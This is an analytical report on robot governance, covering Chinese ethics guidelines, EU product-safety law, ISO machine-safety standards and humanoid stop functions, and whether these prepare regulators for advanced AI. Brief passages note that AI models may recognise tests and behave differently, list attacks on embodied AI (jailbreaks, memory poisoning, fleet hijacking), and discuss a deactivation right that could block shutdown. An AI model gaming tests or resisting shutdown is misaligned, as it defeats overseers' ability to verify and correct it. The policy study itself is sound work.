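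On 30 November China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued advisory ethics guidelines for people who research and develop intelligent robots. According to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*, they advise developers to mark robots clearly as robots and ensure that a human can pause, adjust or terminate them. Developers of companion robots should assess the risk of attachment, give users a way to end the relationship, and never optimise for longer use or stronger attachment. This last recommendation addresses the behaviour PIRG found in toys. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, developers should also repeat the risk assessment after a major upgrade.

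Two days later the industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoids. The proposed requirements include:

- robots must keep telling users that they are robots while switched on;
- users must be able to turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch;
- users must actively confirm any intimate physical contact;
- makers must limit "excessive" emotional companionship, and robots must not encourage dependence;
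- each robot must have a unique, tamper-proof identifier;
- robots must protect privacy automatically in intimate settings, encrypt biometric data and delete data within set time limits;
- whoever scraps a robot must erase its data irreversibly.

The ministry's reasons concern present users. It argued that damaged emotional bonds between people and robots threaten dignity and health, according to TRT Haber's *Çin, insanların robotlara aşık olmasını önlemek için yeni kurallar hazırladı*. It also wants basic companionship and safety functions, especially for older people, to remain available without a paywall.

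In December 2026 the proposal was still a plan to write a standard, although news reports often called it a set of draft rules. No manufacturer had to follow any of the proposed requirements. The ministry invited comments on the plan from 3 to 9 December, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). It proposed eight other mandatory humanoid standards at the same time, including ones on electrical and mechanical safety. The plan allows 18 months for drafting, according to El Comercio's *China lanzará ley para limitar el “acompañamiento emocional excesivo” de robots humanoides*, so a finished text might not appear until mid-2028. After China's standards administration approves such a plan, the responsible ministry must organise drafting, another round of comments and a technical review, as a notice from 国家标准委 (2026) sets out for other standards.

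Manufacturers are helping to write the standards. El Comercio names UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot as participants alongside public bodies and universities. The founder of Unitree and a co-founder of AgiBot are also deputy chairs of the ministry's humanoid standards committee, which a ministry official chairs (MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026)). Standards bodies everywhere rely on industry experts because they know what is feasible, but this creates a conflict of interest, which matters most where the wording is vague. It is easy to check whether a robot has an identifier, but somebody has to define "excessive" companionship, and UBTech has a commercial interest in the definition because it sells companion robots.

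### Would preparation distort the priorities?

The criticism of the preparatory view is that it would skew how an agency with a limited budget chooses its work. An agency meant to prepare for advanced AI has reason to value a case by what it teaches about catastrophic failure. It would attend to a hijacked fleet of delivery robots but not to a lifting machine that wastes nurses' time, even if the machine affected far more people. RAND's sample rules, written with hijacking in mind, would limit a care robot's force but do little for a patient who sees fewer nurses. Another objection is moral. An injured patient is owed protection for her own sake, and an agency that treats her injury mainly as practice is helping her for the wrong reason.

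It can be reasonable to give weight to rare disasters. Suppose a common defect injures 200 people a year, while a mass hijacking has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of injuring a million. The expected number of injuries from the hijacking is 1,000 a year, so the agency should work on that first, other things being equal. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected number falls to 10 and the defect comes first. Officials can count the 200 injuries, but nobody has measured the probability of the hijacking, so an agency that wanted to study hijacking could always choose a probability that justified doing so.

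Supporters of preparation can reply that the same measure often serves both purposes, which makes an incompletely theorized agreement possible. The Chinese guidelines support this reply. They were written out of concern about robots entering homes and workplaces, yet they also instruct developers to check whether a robot's continued learning weakens human oversight. Someone worried about losing control of advanced AI would want the same check.

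There is also some evidence that talk of catastrophe does not crowd out concern about present harm. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate ones. However, the experiments measured public opinion, and budgets are different because money spent on one investigation cannot be spent on another.

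Even a shared measure may need different settings for different aims. Investigators who want to learn how autonomous machines fail would like a robot's recorder to capture everything and keep it for years, while a householder would like it to capture little and delete it soon. The Chinese proposal favors the householder by requiring time limits. Both groups could support a law on robot recorders and still disagree about nearly every number in it. In a private home the householder has the stronger claim, because she lives with the recording every day. A short recording that the robot saves only after a collision would give investigators much of what they need.

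### The Chinese provisions without a body

If robot rules prepare a country for advanced AI, at least some of them should still make sense when no robot is involved. The Chinese provisions vary a good deal in this respect.

| Provision | Where it appears | Sense for an AI system without a body |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that it is a machine | Proposed standard and guidelines | Strong. People can usually see that a humanoid is a machine, but a voice on the phone may fool them |
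| No encouragement of dependence | Proposed standard and guidelines | Strong for chatbots, little for a system that writes software |
| One-touch switch-off of emotional mode | Proposed standard | Easy to add to an app, but the rest of the system keeps running |
| Consent to intimate contact | Proposed standard | None directly. The nearest equivalent is asking before an irreversible act, such as a payment |
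| Tamper-proof identifier | Proposed standard | Weak for a model file, since every copy would have the same one. Operators could identify each running copy instead |
| Erasure of data at scrapping | Proposed standard | Partial. The data is on company servers, and there may be no moment of scrapping |
| Human power to pause or terminate | Guidelines | Vital, but hard to guarantee if copies run on computers the operator cannot reach |
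| New risk assessment after a major upgrade | Guidelines | Strong, since developers often update models |

The provisions on dependence also make sense for AI without a body, since China applied similar ones to chatbots first. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. They cover companion apps and language models that imitate human interaction, require parental consent for children under 14 and bar under-18s from virtual partners, TRT Haber reported. An earlier draft would have banned designs that encourage emotional reliance and required a human to take over a conversation when a user expressed suicidal intent, according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. The draft also required providers to get each user's separate consent before training on their conversations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

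Regulators addressed emotional dependence on software before they turned to humanoids, which counts against the idea that robots are the natural place to practise governing AI. China isn't waiting for its humanoid standards before regulating other AI, since the standards administration's notice also includes a planned mandatory standard on the safety of AI agents.

The ban on optimising for attachment may be the most useful provision to carry over, because it applies to the developer's aims rather than the machine's form. Regulators could extend it to other aims, such as persuading users to buy something or change their vote. To enforce it, inspectors would need to see which measures of success the company uses when it trains and updates its models, which laboratory tests of a finished robot would not reveal.

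## The case that robot governance will not carry over, or will mislead

Sceptics give three reasons to doubt that governing robots prepares governments for advanced AI. Advanced AI has different hazards, so methods developed for robots may miss them. Definitions and committees created for robots may persist even where they suit advanced AI badly. Governments also have few people who understand AI, so those who work on robots have less time for more dangerous systems.

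Someone can accept any one of the claims and reject the others. Few writers have made these claims specifically about robots. The arguments come mostly from lawyers who criticise the use of product-safety law for AI, from researchers who want rules written for the most capable models, and from a long dispute over whether AI policy should deal with present or future problems.

### Different hazards

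Most robot-safety practices depend on some physical fact about robots that does not hold for a general AI model.

| | Robot | General AI model | Practice that depends on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | One place at a time | Runs in data centres, perhaps in several countries, and acts through networks | Site inspection |
| Copying | A factory has to build each unit | Anyone with the file and enough hardware can start another copy | Serial numbers and recalls |
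| Speed | Limited by motors and weight | Can take many actions before a person has read about the first | Human supervision |
| Purpose | The maker states it | Users keep finding new ones | Listing hazards before sale |
| Stopping | Usually possible by cutting power or moving to a safe place | The developer can shut down its own servers, but not copies elsewhere | Emergency stops and safe states |
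| Testing | Mostly behaves in a test as it does in use | May recognise a test and behave differently | Laboratory tests and certificates |

Embodied AI blurs several of these distinctions, since a robot that runs on a general model has a body in one place, but its maker can copy the model. Deceptive behaviour in tests is not entirely new either. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Regulators exposed it in 2015, after researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road. But those engineers knew what they had done, whereas an AI model can pick up such behaviour in training without its developer knowing.

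*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) examines how product-safety law would apply to a general model. The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act took much of its wording from a 2008 EU decision on product safety. It made the "provider" of a chatbot responsible for ensuring that people know they are talking to a machine. That makes sense if a company builds and sells a finished chatbot. But GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, would write a social media post, a fake news article or a fake law, depending on what the user typed. OpenAI could hardly make it end every text with a label such as "#bot". A small firm that adapted the model for a new purpose might also have to carry out its own conformity assessment without the necessary expertise.

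The draft's ban on manipulative AI had a similar gap. It covered systems *intended* to distort people's behaviour, so a vendor could sell a general-purpose system and let the customer configure it to manipulate people. The ban also required physical or psychological harm to an individual, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that harm can build up without any single serious event. A companion robot that slowly makes its owner dependent can cause harm in this way, so product-safety law for robots shares some of the weaknesses they criticise.

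Other researchers want rules designed for the most capable models from the start. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, gives three reasons: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and a model's capabilities can spread widely. It proposes registration and reporting requirements for developers, and safety standards that a regulator could enforce. These standards would include risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny, and monitoring after release. All of these would be familiar to makers of medical robots, so rules written specifically for AI may still use the same tools, but with different tests.

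The best reply to the argument from hazards is that it counts against methods more than against legal powers or skills. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe the powers of Europe's market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce product law. These authorities can demand information, fine companies and withdraw products. They can also order online services, including those that sell access to AI models, to stop offering a product. These powers apply whether or not the product is a physical machine.

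Even when a power carries over, it can achieve little if the authorities lack the staff to use it. The draft AI Act expected the same authorities to look for unlabelled deepfakes on social networks and to scrutinise the algorithms used in welfare systems. The Commission estimated that enforcing the whole Act would take between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff at member-state level, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called dangerously optimistic. By comparison, the larger data protection authorities had hundreds of staff.

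If the hazards of robots and general AI models differ as much as sceptics think, methods that rely on a stated purpose, a fixed location or repeatable behaviour should need so much rewriting for general models that little of the robot version survives. Regulators would then do better to borrow from computer security or start afresh. The sceptics' case would look much weaker if a regulator used a power first written for machines to make a developer correct a dangerous model.

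### Lock-in

Even people who see that a rule fits badly may be unable to change it. Stix and Maas mention this danger when they warn that early framings of AI policy could lock in path dependencies. Sceptics fear that if governments start with robots, they will frame AI policy as a matter of machine safety.

Robot governance could mislead through its standards committees, because a hurried legislature can easily send the next problem to a committee that already exists. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write harmonised standards for European product law, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the real rule-making for AI would arguably occur in this standard-setting. They point out that consumer groups lack the resources to participate fully and that the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards. They also object that electrical standards bodies with no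 experience of fundamental rights would write rules that affect those rights.

Industry can also gain influence where standards are written. Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies come to steer the regulator's decisions. A large company can do this without bribery by paying engineers to attend years of meetings, which a charity cannot afford to do. Makers of welding arms have little reason to care about the rules for chatbots, so the greater risk probably comes from companies, such as Google, that develop both robots and general AI models. Such a company could help write a lenient robot standard and later propose it as the template for AI rules.

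A flawed law can also do more damage than a useless one, because it can block later corrections. Under maximum harmonisation, EU member states may not add their own requirements in an area that an EU law covers. The 2021 draft of the AI Act covered all AI systems but placed most of its duties on high-risk ones. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that national governments could therefore lose the power to restrict other systems, even though the EU imposed almost no rules on them. For example, a country that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI products would have had to rely on narrow exceptions and the Commission's approval.

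Ning and Ding (2026) argue in *Beyond Tools and Persons* that the categories lawmakers choose early in a technology's life can last for decades. Their example is the common carrier, a business that has to serve all customers on fair terms. Lawmakers applied the category to railways and telegraphs, and it still shapes telecommunications law. American regulators moved internet providers into it in 2015, out in 2017 and back in 2024, before a federal court took them out again in January 2025. The example supports the claim that old categories persist, but persistence isn't always bad, since this category also gave regulators a ready-made duty of fair treatment.

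Supporters of robot governance can answer that legislatures know how to limit lock-in. A review clause requires officials to re-examine a law by a set date, and Ning and Ding themselves hope to use the AI Act's planned review to change its categories. Over about two decades, lawmakers also changed European product law by adding checks on products already in use, inspired by the monitoring of medicines for side effects. But governments may not have two decades to adapt to advanced AI. A review also gives companies that have adjusted to a rule a chance to defend it. A sunset clause, under which the rule lapses unless the legislature renews it, puts more pressure on those companies, but people lose their protection if the legislature can't agree on a replacement.

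Another remedy is to write rules in general terms. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) cites a proposal of this kind and gives the example of requiring developers to choose the AI design that benefits society more. Such a rule would still apply after almost any change in technology, but an inspector could not tell whether a company had broken it. More precise rules are easier to enforce but go out of date sooner.

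If the lock-in claim is right, legislatures will assign AI to committees and legal definitions originally created for machines, and arrangements known to suit AI poorly will survive at least one formal review because somebody benefits from them. If reviews regularly remove those arrangements, or if governments set up separate bodies for advanced AI without much resistance from existing ones, lock-in is weaker than sceptics fear.

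### Classifying systems by their place in social life

Ning and Ding want to replace the categories before they harden. They argue that the law recognises only tools and persons, and that a companion robot fits neither. Instead of asking whether something is a machine, they would ask how deeply it has become part of human life. An assessor would score each system as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions:

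- cyber, which covers computing, memory and decisions made without a person;
- physical, which covers movement and handling objects;
- social, which covers relationships and people's dependence on the system;
- thinking, which covers setting goals, planning and adapting.

The pattern of scores would put the system in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Pattern | Examples | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
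| Confined actors | One or two dimensions at moderate or deep, with social minimal | Factory arms, recommendation algorithms, diagnostic AI | Stronger product liability and safety certification |
| Socially-aware interactors | Three or more dimensions, with social at least moderate | Companion robots, AI tutors | Duties of care, disclosure, continuity of service and limited rights for the system |
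| Integrated agents | All four dimensions deep, with long-term goals | Future AGI systems, autonomous city infrastructure | A limited form of legal personhood, like a company's |

Manufacturers would score their own systems, accredited bodies would check the scores, and a regulator would keep a register and settle disputes. Assessors would review a system again after a major software update, after a set period such as 12 months, or when users reported that their relationship with it had changed. A cleaning robot could therefore move up a tier if it became an old man's main companion, even if its hardware and software stayed the same.

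The scheme has a clear advantage for social harms. A child can become attached to a tutor on a screen as well as to a robot tutor, and the same duties would apply to both. Rules based on social role would have covered both the Moxie robot and a companion chatbot.

Ning and Ding's classification works much less well for advanced AI. A system that finds weaknesses in computer networks and plans attacks on its own would score deep on the cyber and thinking dimensions but could score minimal on the physical and social ones. That would make it a confined actor, in the same tier as a factory arm, and Ning and Ding describe that tier as having bounded impact. The top tier requires deep scores on all four dimensions, which an AGI without a body could not have, even though future AGI is one of their examples of that tier. A driverless lorry with moderate scores on everything except social seems to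 fit no tier.

Ning and Ding acknowledge that nobody has validated the combined scores and that the boundaries need more precision. They also expect that some manufacturers would hide social features to stay in a lower tier, and that systems which rarely deal with people may need different definitions. Yet they want an international task force to deliver a draft by mid-2027. Their own account of how long early categories last is a reason to test the scheme before making it a standard.

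One of the limited rights would protect a system from "arbitrary deactivation". It is meant to protect the people who depend on the system. It makes sense for a companion robot whose maker wants to shut it down to cut costs, although it could not have kept a bankrupt company's servers running. For advanced AI, the same right could give a developer grounds to contest an emergency shutdown. A legislature could exempt safety orders, but it might forget to.

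### Competition for attention and experts

The claim that robots distract from advanced AI reverses a more familiar complaint. In 2016 the researcher Kate Crawford wrote in the *New York Times* that worry about superintelligent machines distracted from AI systems that already discriminated against people. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared such worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Baum calls people with this outlook "presentists" and their opponents "futurists". Many futurists argue that future lives count as much as present ones and that, because there could be vastly more of them, even a small chance of AI ending or transforming civilisation outweighs most present problems. On that view, most of the time experts spend on products such as robot vacuum cleaners is probably wasted.

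In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. They show how this can lead to misunderstandings. For example, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni tried to rebut the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon, but Bostrom's argument never depended on it arriving soon.

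Their four questions also show that "work on robots" is too broad a category to treat as a single competitor for attention. A rule about machines that lift people in care homes deals with existing technology and harms that are immediate, well understood and limited. A rule against hijacking whole fleets of robots deals with similar machines, but the harm is uncertain and could be extreme. A futurist might resent time spent on the first rule and welcome the second.

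Several authors reply that present work helps with future problems. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that policies and collaborations formed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. Baum expects near-term policy to teach officials and lawyers how AI works and to create government jobs for people with technical backgrounds, although he admits that private companies pay far more. As evidence, he cites three legal scholars who had already learned some of the technical details. They studied open robotics, driverless cars and autonomous weapons, so all three had come to AI through machines. This is small but direct support for the preparatory argument, because it shows that robots can draw people into the subject. It does not show that those people go on to improve the governance of advanced AI.

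More recent studies have examined the complaint that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harm, and their reasoning also applies to the reverse complaint, that work on robots distracts from advanced AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the original complaint into steps, one of which is that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI. They found no evidence for this and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They add that more money could pay for work on present and future problems together. A sceptic about robot governance has the same burden of proof, and has to show that a government would have done more about advanced AI if it hadn't spent money on robots, not only that it funds one and neglects the other.

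The survey experiments of Hoes and Gilardi suggest that public attention, at least, is not a fixed quantity. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats their result as a reason to presume that claims of distraction are generally false. That goes too far because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are the resources that the argument about robots concerns.

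Attention to present harms may even increase support for governing advanced AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that those about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern about AI. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. If so, a campaign about companion robots might win more votes for an AI regulator than a campaign about superintelligence. But voters who want protection from manipulative toys may not support spending on tests for dangerous capabilities.

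Only one published paper claims that attention to one kind of risk changed a law, and it too concerns the opposite direction. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that "safety" in the EU's 2021 draft AI Act meant the safety of people, and that by December 2023, after AI safety had become a popular cause, the word referred more to the AI itself. A change in wording is weak evidence of a change in priorities, and the Act as adopted still lists protecting health, safety and fundamental rights among its purposes.

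Staff time is harder to share than public concern, but how much of it robot governance takes from advanced AI depends on who does the work. A machine-learning engineer who assesses a humanoid's control software might otherwise be testing language models, while an inspector who checks the guards around a factory arm would not. The loss should therefore be greatest for robots that run on general AI models, which are also the ones from which a regulator could learn most about advanced AI. Legislators' time is limited too, although Representative Obernolte has worked on both a robotics commission and a bill on the most capable AI systems.

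If sceptics are right, an agency with a fixed budget that takes on embodied AI is likely to test fewer general models, or test them later, than a similar agency that does not. If Baum is right, some of the engineers it hires for robots will probably move to advanced AI later, and the agency will probably need less time to start that work. Comparing the staffing records and budgets of such agencies could show which happens, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

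## Do machine-safety methods work when the machine is general?

Sceptics expect little of machine safety to apply to advanced AI. We can check this one step at a time, because engineers use much the same method for a bread slicer, a printing press and a robot arm. The method comes from ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery — General principles for design*, which committees use as the basis for narrower standards on particular kinds of machine.

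### From intended use to warnings

Suppose a food company wants a robot arm to pack jars into boxes. Its engineers would work through these steps:

1. They set the machine's limits, which ISO divides mainly into use, space and time. The arm will pack sealed jars of up to a kilogram, inside a marked area, for ten years. The engineers also consider misuse that they can reasonably foresee, such as a worker reaching past the moving arm to straighten a box.
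2. They list the hazards at every stage of the machine's life, from transport and assembly to scrapping. The arm could hit someone, trap a hand against the conveyor or drop a jar.
3. They estimate the severity and likelihood of each one.
4. They decide which risks are too high, reduce those, and go through the list again, because a fix can create a new hazard. A heavy guard door, for example, can crush fingers.

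Engineers reduce risk in a fixed order, which IDEC, a manufacturer of safety switches, calls the three-step method. They first try to design the hazard out, perhaps with a lighter arm or rounded edges. They then add guards and protective devices, such as a fence or a sensor that stops the arm. Warnings and training come last because they only work if people follow them.

The method has limits even for ordinary machines. Foreseeable misuse mostly means mistakes and shortcuts, not sabotage. ISO 12100 also leaves out harm to domestic animals, property and the environment, so it would not cover the loss if a program emptied somebody's bank account.

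### The standards for robots

ISO 10218 applies the method to industrial robots in two parts. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot as it leaves the manufacturer, when it usually has no gripper and no task, and treats it as "partly completed machinery". ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation. The integrator, the firm that adds the gripper, conveyor and fence, has to make that installation safe.

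The new edition avoids the popular term "collaborative robot" because engineers can validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot by itself. For example, an arm that is harmless with a foam gripper is dangerous with a knife. The standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public and have working adults as operators.

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains how the new edition limits injury when people and robots touch. The edition sets pressure limits, which matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad contact. It also distinguishes a trapped hand from an arm that the robot pushes aside. Very weak robots now have their own class with lighter requirements. In September 2026 the EU made both parts harmonised standards under its existing machinery law.

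ISO 13482 covers robots outside industry. The 2014 edition deals with personal care robots, and the revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends it to service robots in both personal and commercial use. The final draft entered the approval stage on 24 July 2025, according to *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a catalogue entry from DPS, Albania's standards body. It was still awaiting approval in June 2026. Service robots are harder to assess because their users can be of any age or ability, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft of rules common to industrial and service robots. Toddlers, for example, can't be trained to stay behind a line as packers can.

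BS 8611 adds ethical hazards, including psychological and social ones, to the list (BSI, 2023). The designer's job is still to identify each hazard and reduce the risk. For a care robot, the designer might list the risk that a resident comes to depend on it, then change how it asks for attention. Physical and ethical hazards overlap, since a machine that might hit people also frightens them. Because BS 8611 is only guidance, nobody could claim compliance with the 2016 edition, according to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*.

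### How far a robot must stay from a person

Some robots work without a fence. They slow down as a person approaches and stop before contact, so engineers need to know how close the person can come before the robot must begin to stop. Engineers calculate this distance by adding up everything that could close the gap before the robot has stopped. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) lists the terms in this sum. The example below uses the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, and the other inputs are illustrative.

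| What closes the gap | Input | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s for 0.1 s + 0.3 s | 0.64 m |
| The robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 m/s for 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| The robot moves while braking evenly | From 1 m/s to rest in 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| A hand reaches past the sensor before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.20 m |
| Error in the person's measured position | Assumed | 0.08 m |
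| Error in the robot's measured position | Assumed | 0.02 m |
| **Total** | | **1.19 m** |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the distance, so a quick stop matters more than it may seem. If the robot took 0.2 seconds to react instead of 0.1, the distance would rise to 1.45 metres. If the robot moved at 0.25 metres per second and braked equally hard, the distance would fall to about 0.61 metres.

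Such a calculation is easy to check, as a published example shows. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 metres for an arm moving at 5 metres per second, before adding the two terms that depend on the sensor. It assumes that the arm stops within 0.05 metres in a tenth of a second. An arm that braked evenly over that time would travel 0.25 metres, which would raise the total to 0.436 metres. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 metres, including the sensor terms, for an arm moving at a tenth of that speed.

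Engineers' calculation of a safe distance from a robot is only as reliable as its inputs. The distance may be too short if it assumes a walking adult and a child runs toward the robot, or if the robot takes longer to stop than the engineers measured.

### How often a safety function may fail

The distance is also useless if the robot does not stop. The sensor, the controller and the parts that halt the motors together form a safety function. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a to e, with e the strictest, by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour of operation. A failure is dangerous if the function could not do its job when needed, even if nobody is injured.

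Level d allows between 10<sup>-7</sup> and 10<sup>-6</sup> dangerous failures per hour, or one every million to ten million hours. IBF Solutions reports that this level is the default for the protective stop, which a sensor triggers, and that the emergency stop has the less demanding level c. Engineers treat the emergency stop's red button as a backup because somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button.

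These small probabilities add up over a large fleet. If 100,000 robots each work 2,000 hours a year, they work 200 million hours in total. With one level d safety function on each robot, the fleet would have 20 to 200 dangerous failures of that function a year. Most would hurt nobody. If someone needed the stop during 1 in 50 of these failures, it would fail to protect between 0.4 and 4 people a year.

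If the failures are independent, they occur one at a time and technicians can repair each robot. With an average of 20 failures a year, there would almost never be more than 40 in one year, and the manufacturer would have time to spot a pattern.

One faulty software update breaks this assumption. If it made every robot ignore its stop signal, all 100,000 safety functions would fail overnight. If the chance of such an update is 1 in 1,000 each year, it adds an average of only 100 failures a year, which is close to the ordinary range. But the average hides the event that matters most, a year in which all 100,000 fail together. The failures in RAND's hijacking scenario also have a common cause, but there someone triggers them deliberately.

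The standards consider shared failures, but only within one machine. Many safety functions have two channels, so that one still works if the other fails. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, explain that such a design must score at least 65 points on a checklist of protections against faults that would disable both channels. In a parallel calculation, engineers assume that 10% of failures affect both. Neither method covers failures shared by thousands of robots that run the same software.

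The hourly figures come mainly from data on parts, such as how many times a switch can operate before it wears out. Software does not wear out, so engineers rely on rules for how to write, test and change it. A manufacturer can also limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to 1,000 robots first and waiting before updating the rest. It can keep the stop function on separate hardware that ordinary updates cannot change.

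### Robots that need power to stand

Separate hardware works for an arm because its stop function only has to cut the power and apply the brakes. A humanoid has to keep balancing or it falls. t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen* reports that Digit, a humanoid warehouse robot about 1.8 metres tall and weighing 65 kilograms, collapsed face first onto a concrete floor at a trade fair in March 2025. Cutting the power to a humanoid would probably make it fall too. Aaron Prather, who chairs an IEEE expert group on humanoids, told the magazine that the usual red button does not really work for them.

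Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this problem the "fail-passive gap". They built a safety system around a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved one-inch cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre work area. A light curtain, which detects anyone who breaks its beams, covered the open side. If someone crossed it or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a wireless stop signal to the robot, which had to stand still and keep its balance. A person had to reset the system before the robot could move again.

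The researchers then worked along the chain from sensor to robot to find where the standard method stopped working. In a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, the parts that detect the danger and issue the stop command have a combined failure rate of about 5.9 × 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour, or one dangerous failure in roughly 170 million hours, which is well within level e. Two heavy switches then cut the power, and engineers can calculate a failure rate for those too. The humanoid replaces the switches with its balancing software, which runs on a computer without a safety rating. Nobody has a failure rate for that part, so the complete chain has no performance level.

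Ding and colleagues also left the robot's own obstacle detection out of the safety argument because they had not established that it would work independently. This is only a feasibility study of one robot, and Ding and colleagues work for the company that sells the safety controller. Still, it shows the specific problem, which is that people outside the robot can very reliably send it an order to stop but still depend on the robot to carry out the order.

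The humanoid also complicates the separation distance. A robot with one foot in the air may have to finish its step before it can stand still. If that takes one second after a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a person walking towards the robot covers 1.76 metres before it stops. The formula also has no term for a tall machine falling over.

Engineers are working on a safe state that a humanoid can reach in stages. Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, suggests that a robot might put down its load and get onto its hands and knees before switching off. Another approach is to train a neural network to predict whether the robot can still stop safely and to intervene before it no longer can. Ding and colleagues object that this gives a level of confidence rather than a certifiable guarantee.

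ISO's project 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap in the rules. According to the proposal, as circulated by MTA, a British trade association, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, the standard on driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces. The new standard will apply to robots with "actively controlled stability", however many legs or wheels they have. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and that publication was planned for 2028.

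Federico Vicentini, who leads the working group and heads product safety at Boston Dynamics, told t3n that the group wants to standardise the goal and leave the method to designers. This suits a young technology, but it makes an assessor's job harder because each manufacturer may offer a different kind of stop. ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* excludes robots in non-industrial settings, so a humanoid that helps an older person at home would need other rules.

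### Testing robots that run on general models

A general AI model makes it harder to predict what a robot will do and whether it will be able to stop. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 500 papers and found that each added ability gives attackers another way in. They can make a robot's camera system misread a stop sign, jailbreak a robot that follows spoken instructions, or plant false information in a robot's memory that it may keep acting on. An early error can also spread, so that a misidentified object leads to a bad plan and then a dangerous movement.

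This makes listing hazards one by one less effective, because the danger may come from several small errors combining. But the review mostly covers attacks devised by researchers, so it cannot show how often such attacks happen to robots in use.

Most tests of embodied AI ask whether the robot finishes its task. EmbodiedBench, for example, has 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments. A robot could pass such a test by taking a short cut through a room it was not allowed to enter. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, propose to test whether people can keep the robot under control when something changes. Their benchmark covers seven areas:

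- whether the robot uses abilities that it has no permission to use;
- whether it still obeys its limits when sensors or other conditions deteriorate;
- whether it recovers safely from failures;
- whether its rules still work on another robot or at another site;
- whether it remains safe after a software upgrade;
- how quickly a person can intervene;
- whether its records show what happened and who authorised it.

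Testers would run a scenario, introduce a disturbance and count the violations. The upgrade test directly addresses the faulty update in the fleet example. The time a person needs to intervene matters for the same reason as reaction time in the separation distance, because the robot keeps acting until the intervention takes effect.

Qin and colleagues developed the benchmark as part of a larger programme that includes their own robot software, so their tests could favour robots built in the same way. They disclose that this design has not completed peer review. Before a tester can count violations, somebody also has to decide what the robot may do, which is difficult for a household robot that gets new requests every day.

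Even a perfect benchmark score would provide little evidence about rare failures. If a robot completes *n* independent trials without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A robot that performed 1,128 tasks without endangering anyone could therefore still have a dangerous error rate as high as 0.27% per task. At 20 tasks an hour, that would be about one dangerous error every 19 hours, more than 50,000 times the maximum rate at level d.

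This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because a dangerous error in a task is not the same as the failure of a safety function. To show by testing alone that a function meets the upper limit of level d, a manufacturer would need about 3 million hours without a failure. A thousand robots working 2,000 hours a year would take 18 months to reach that total. Strictly speaking, the manufacturer would have to restart the test after an update to the model.

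### Which assumptions hold

Machine-safety methods work best when the machine's use is defined, engineers can list the hazards, it has a safe state, and failures are independent and measurable. A fixed robot arm meets most of these conditions, but a general AI model meets few.

| Assumption | Fixed arm | Walking humanoid | General AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
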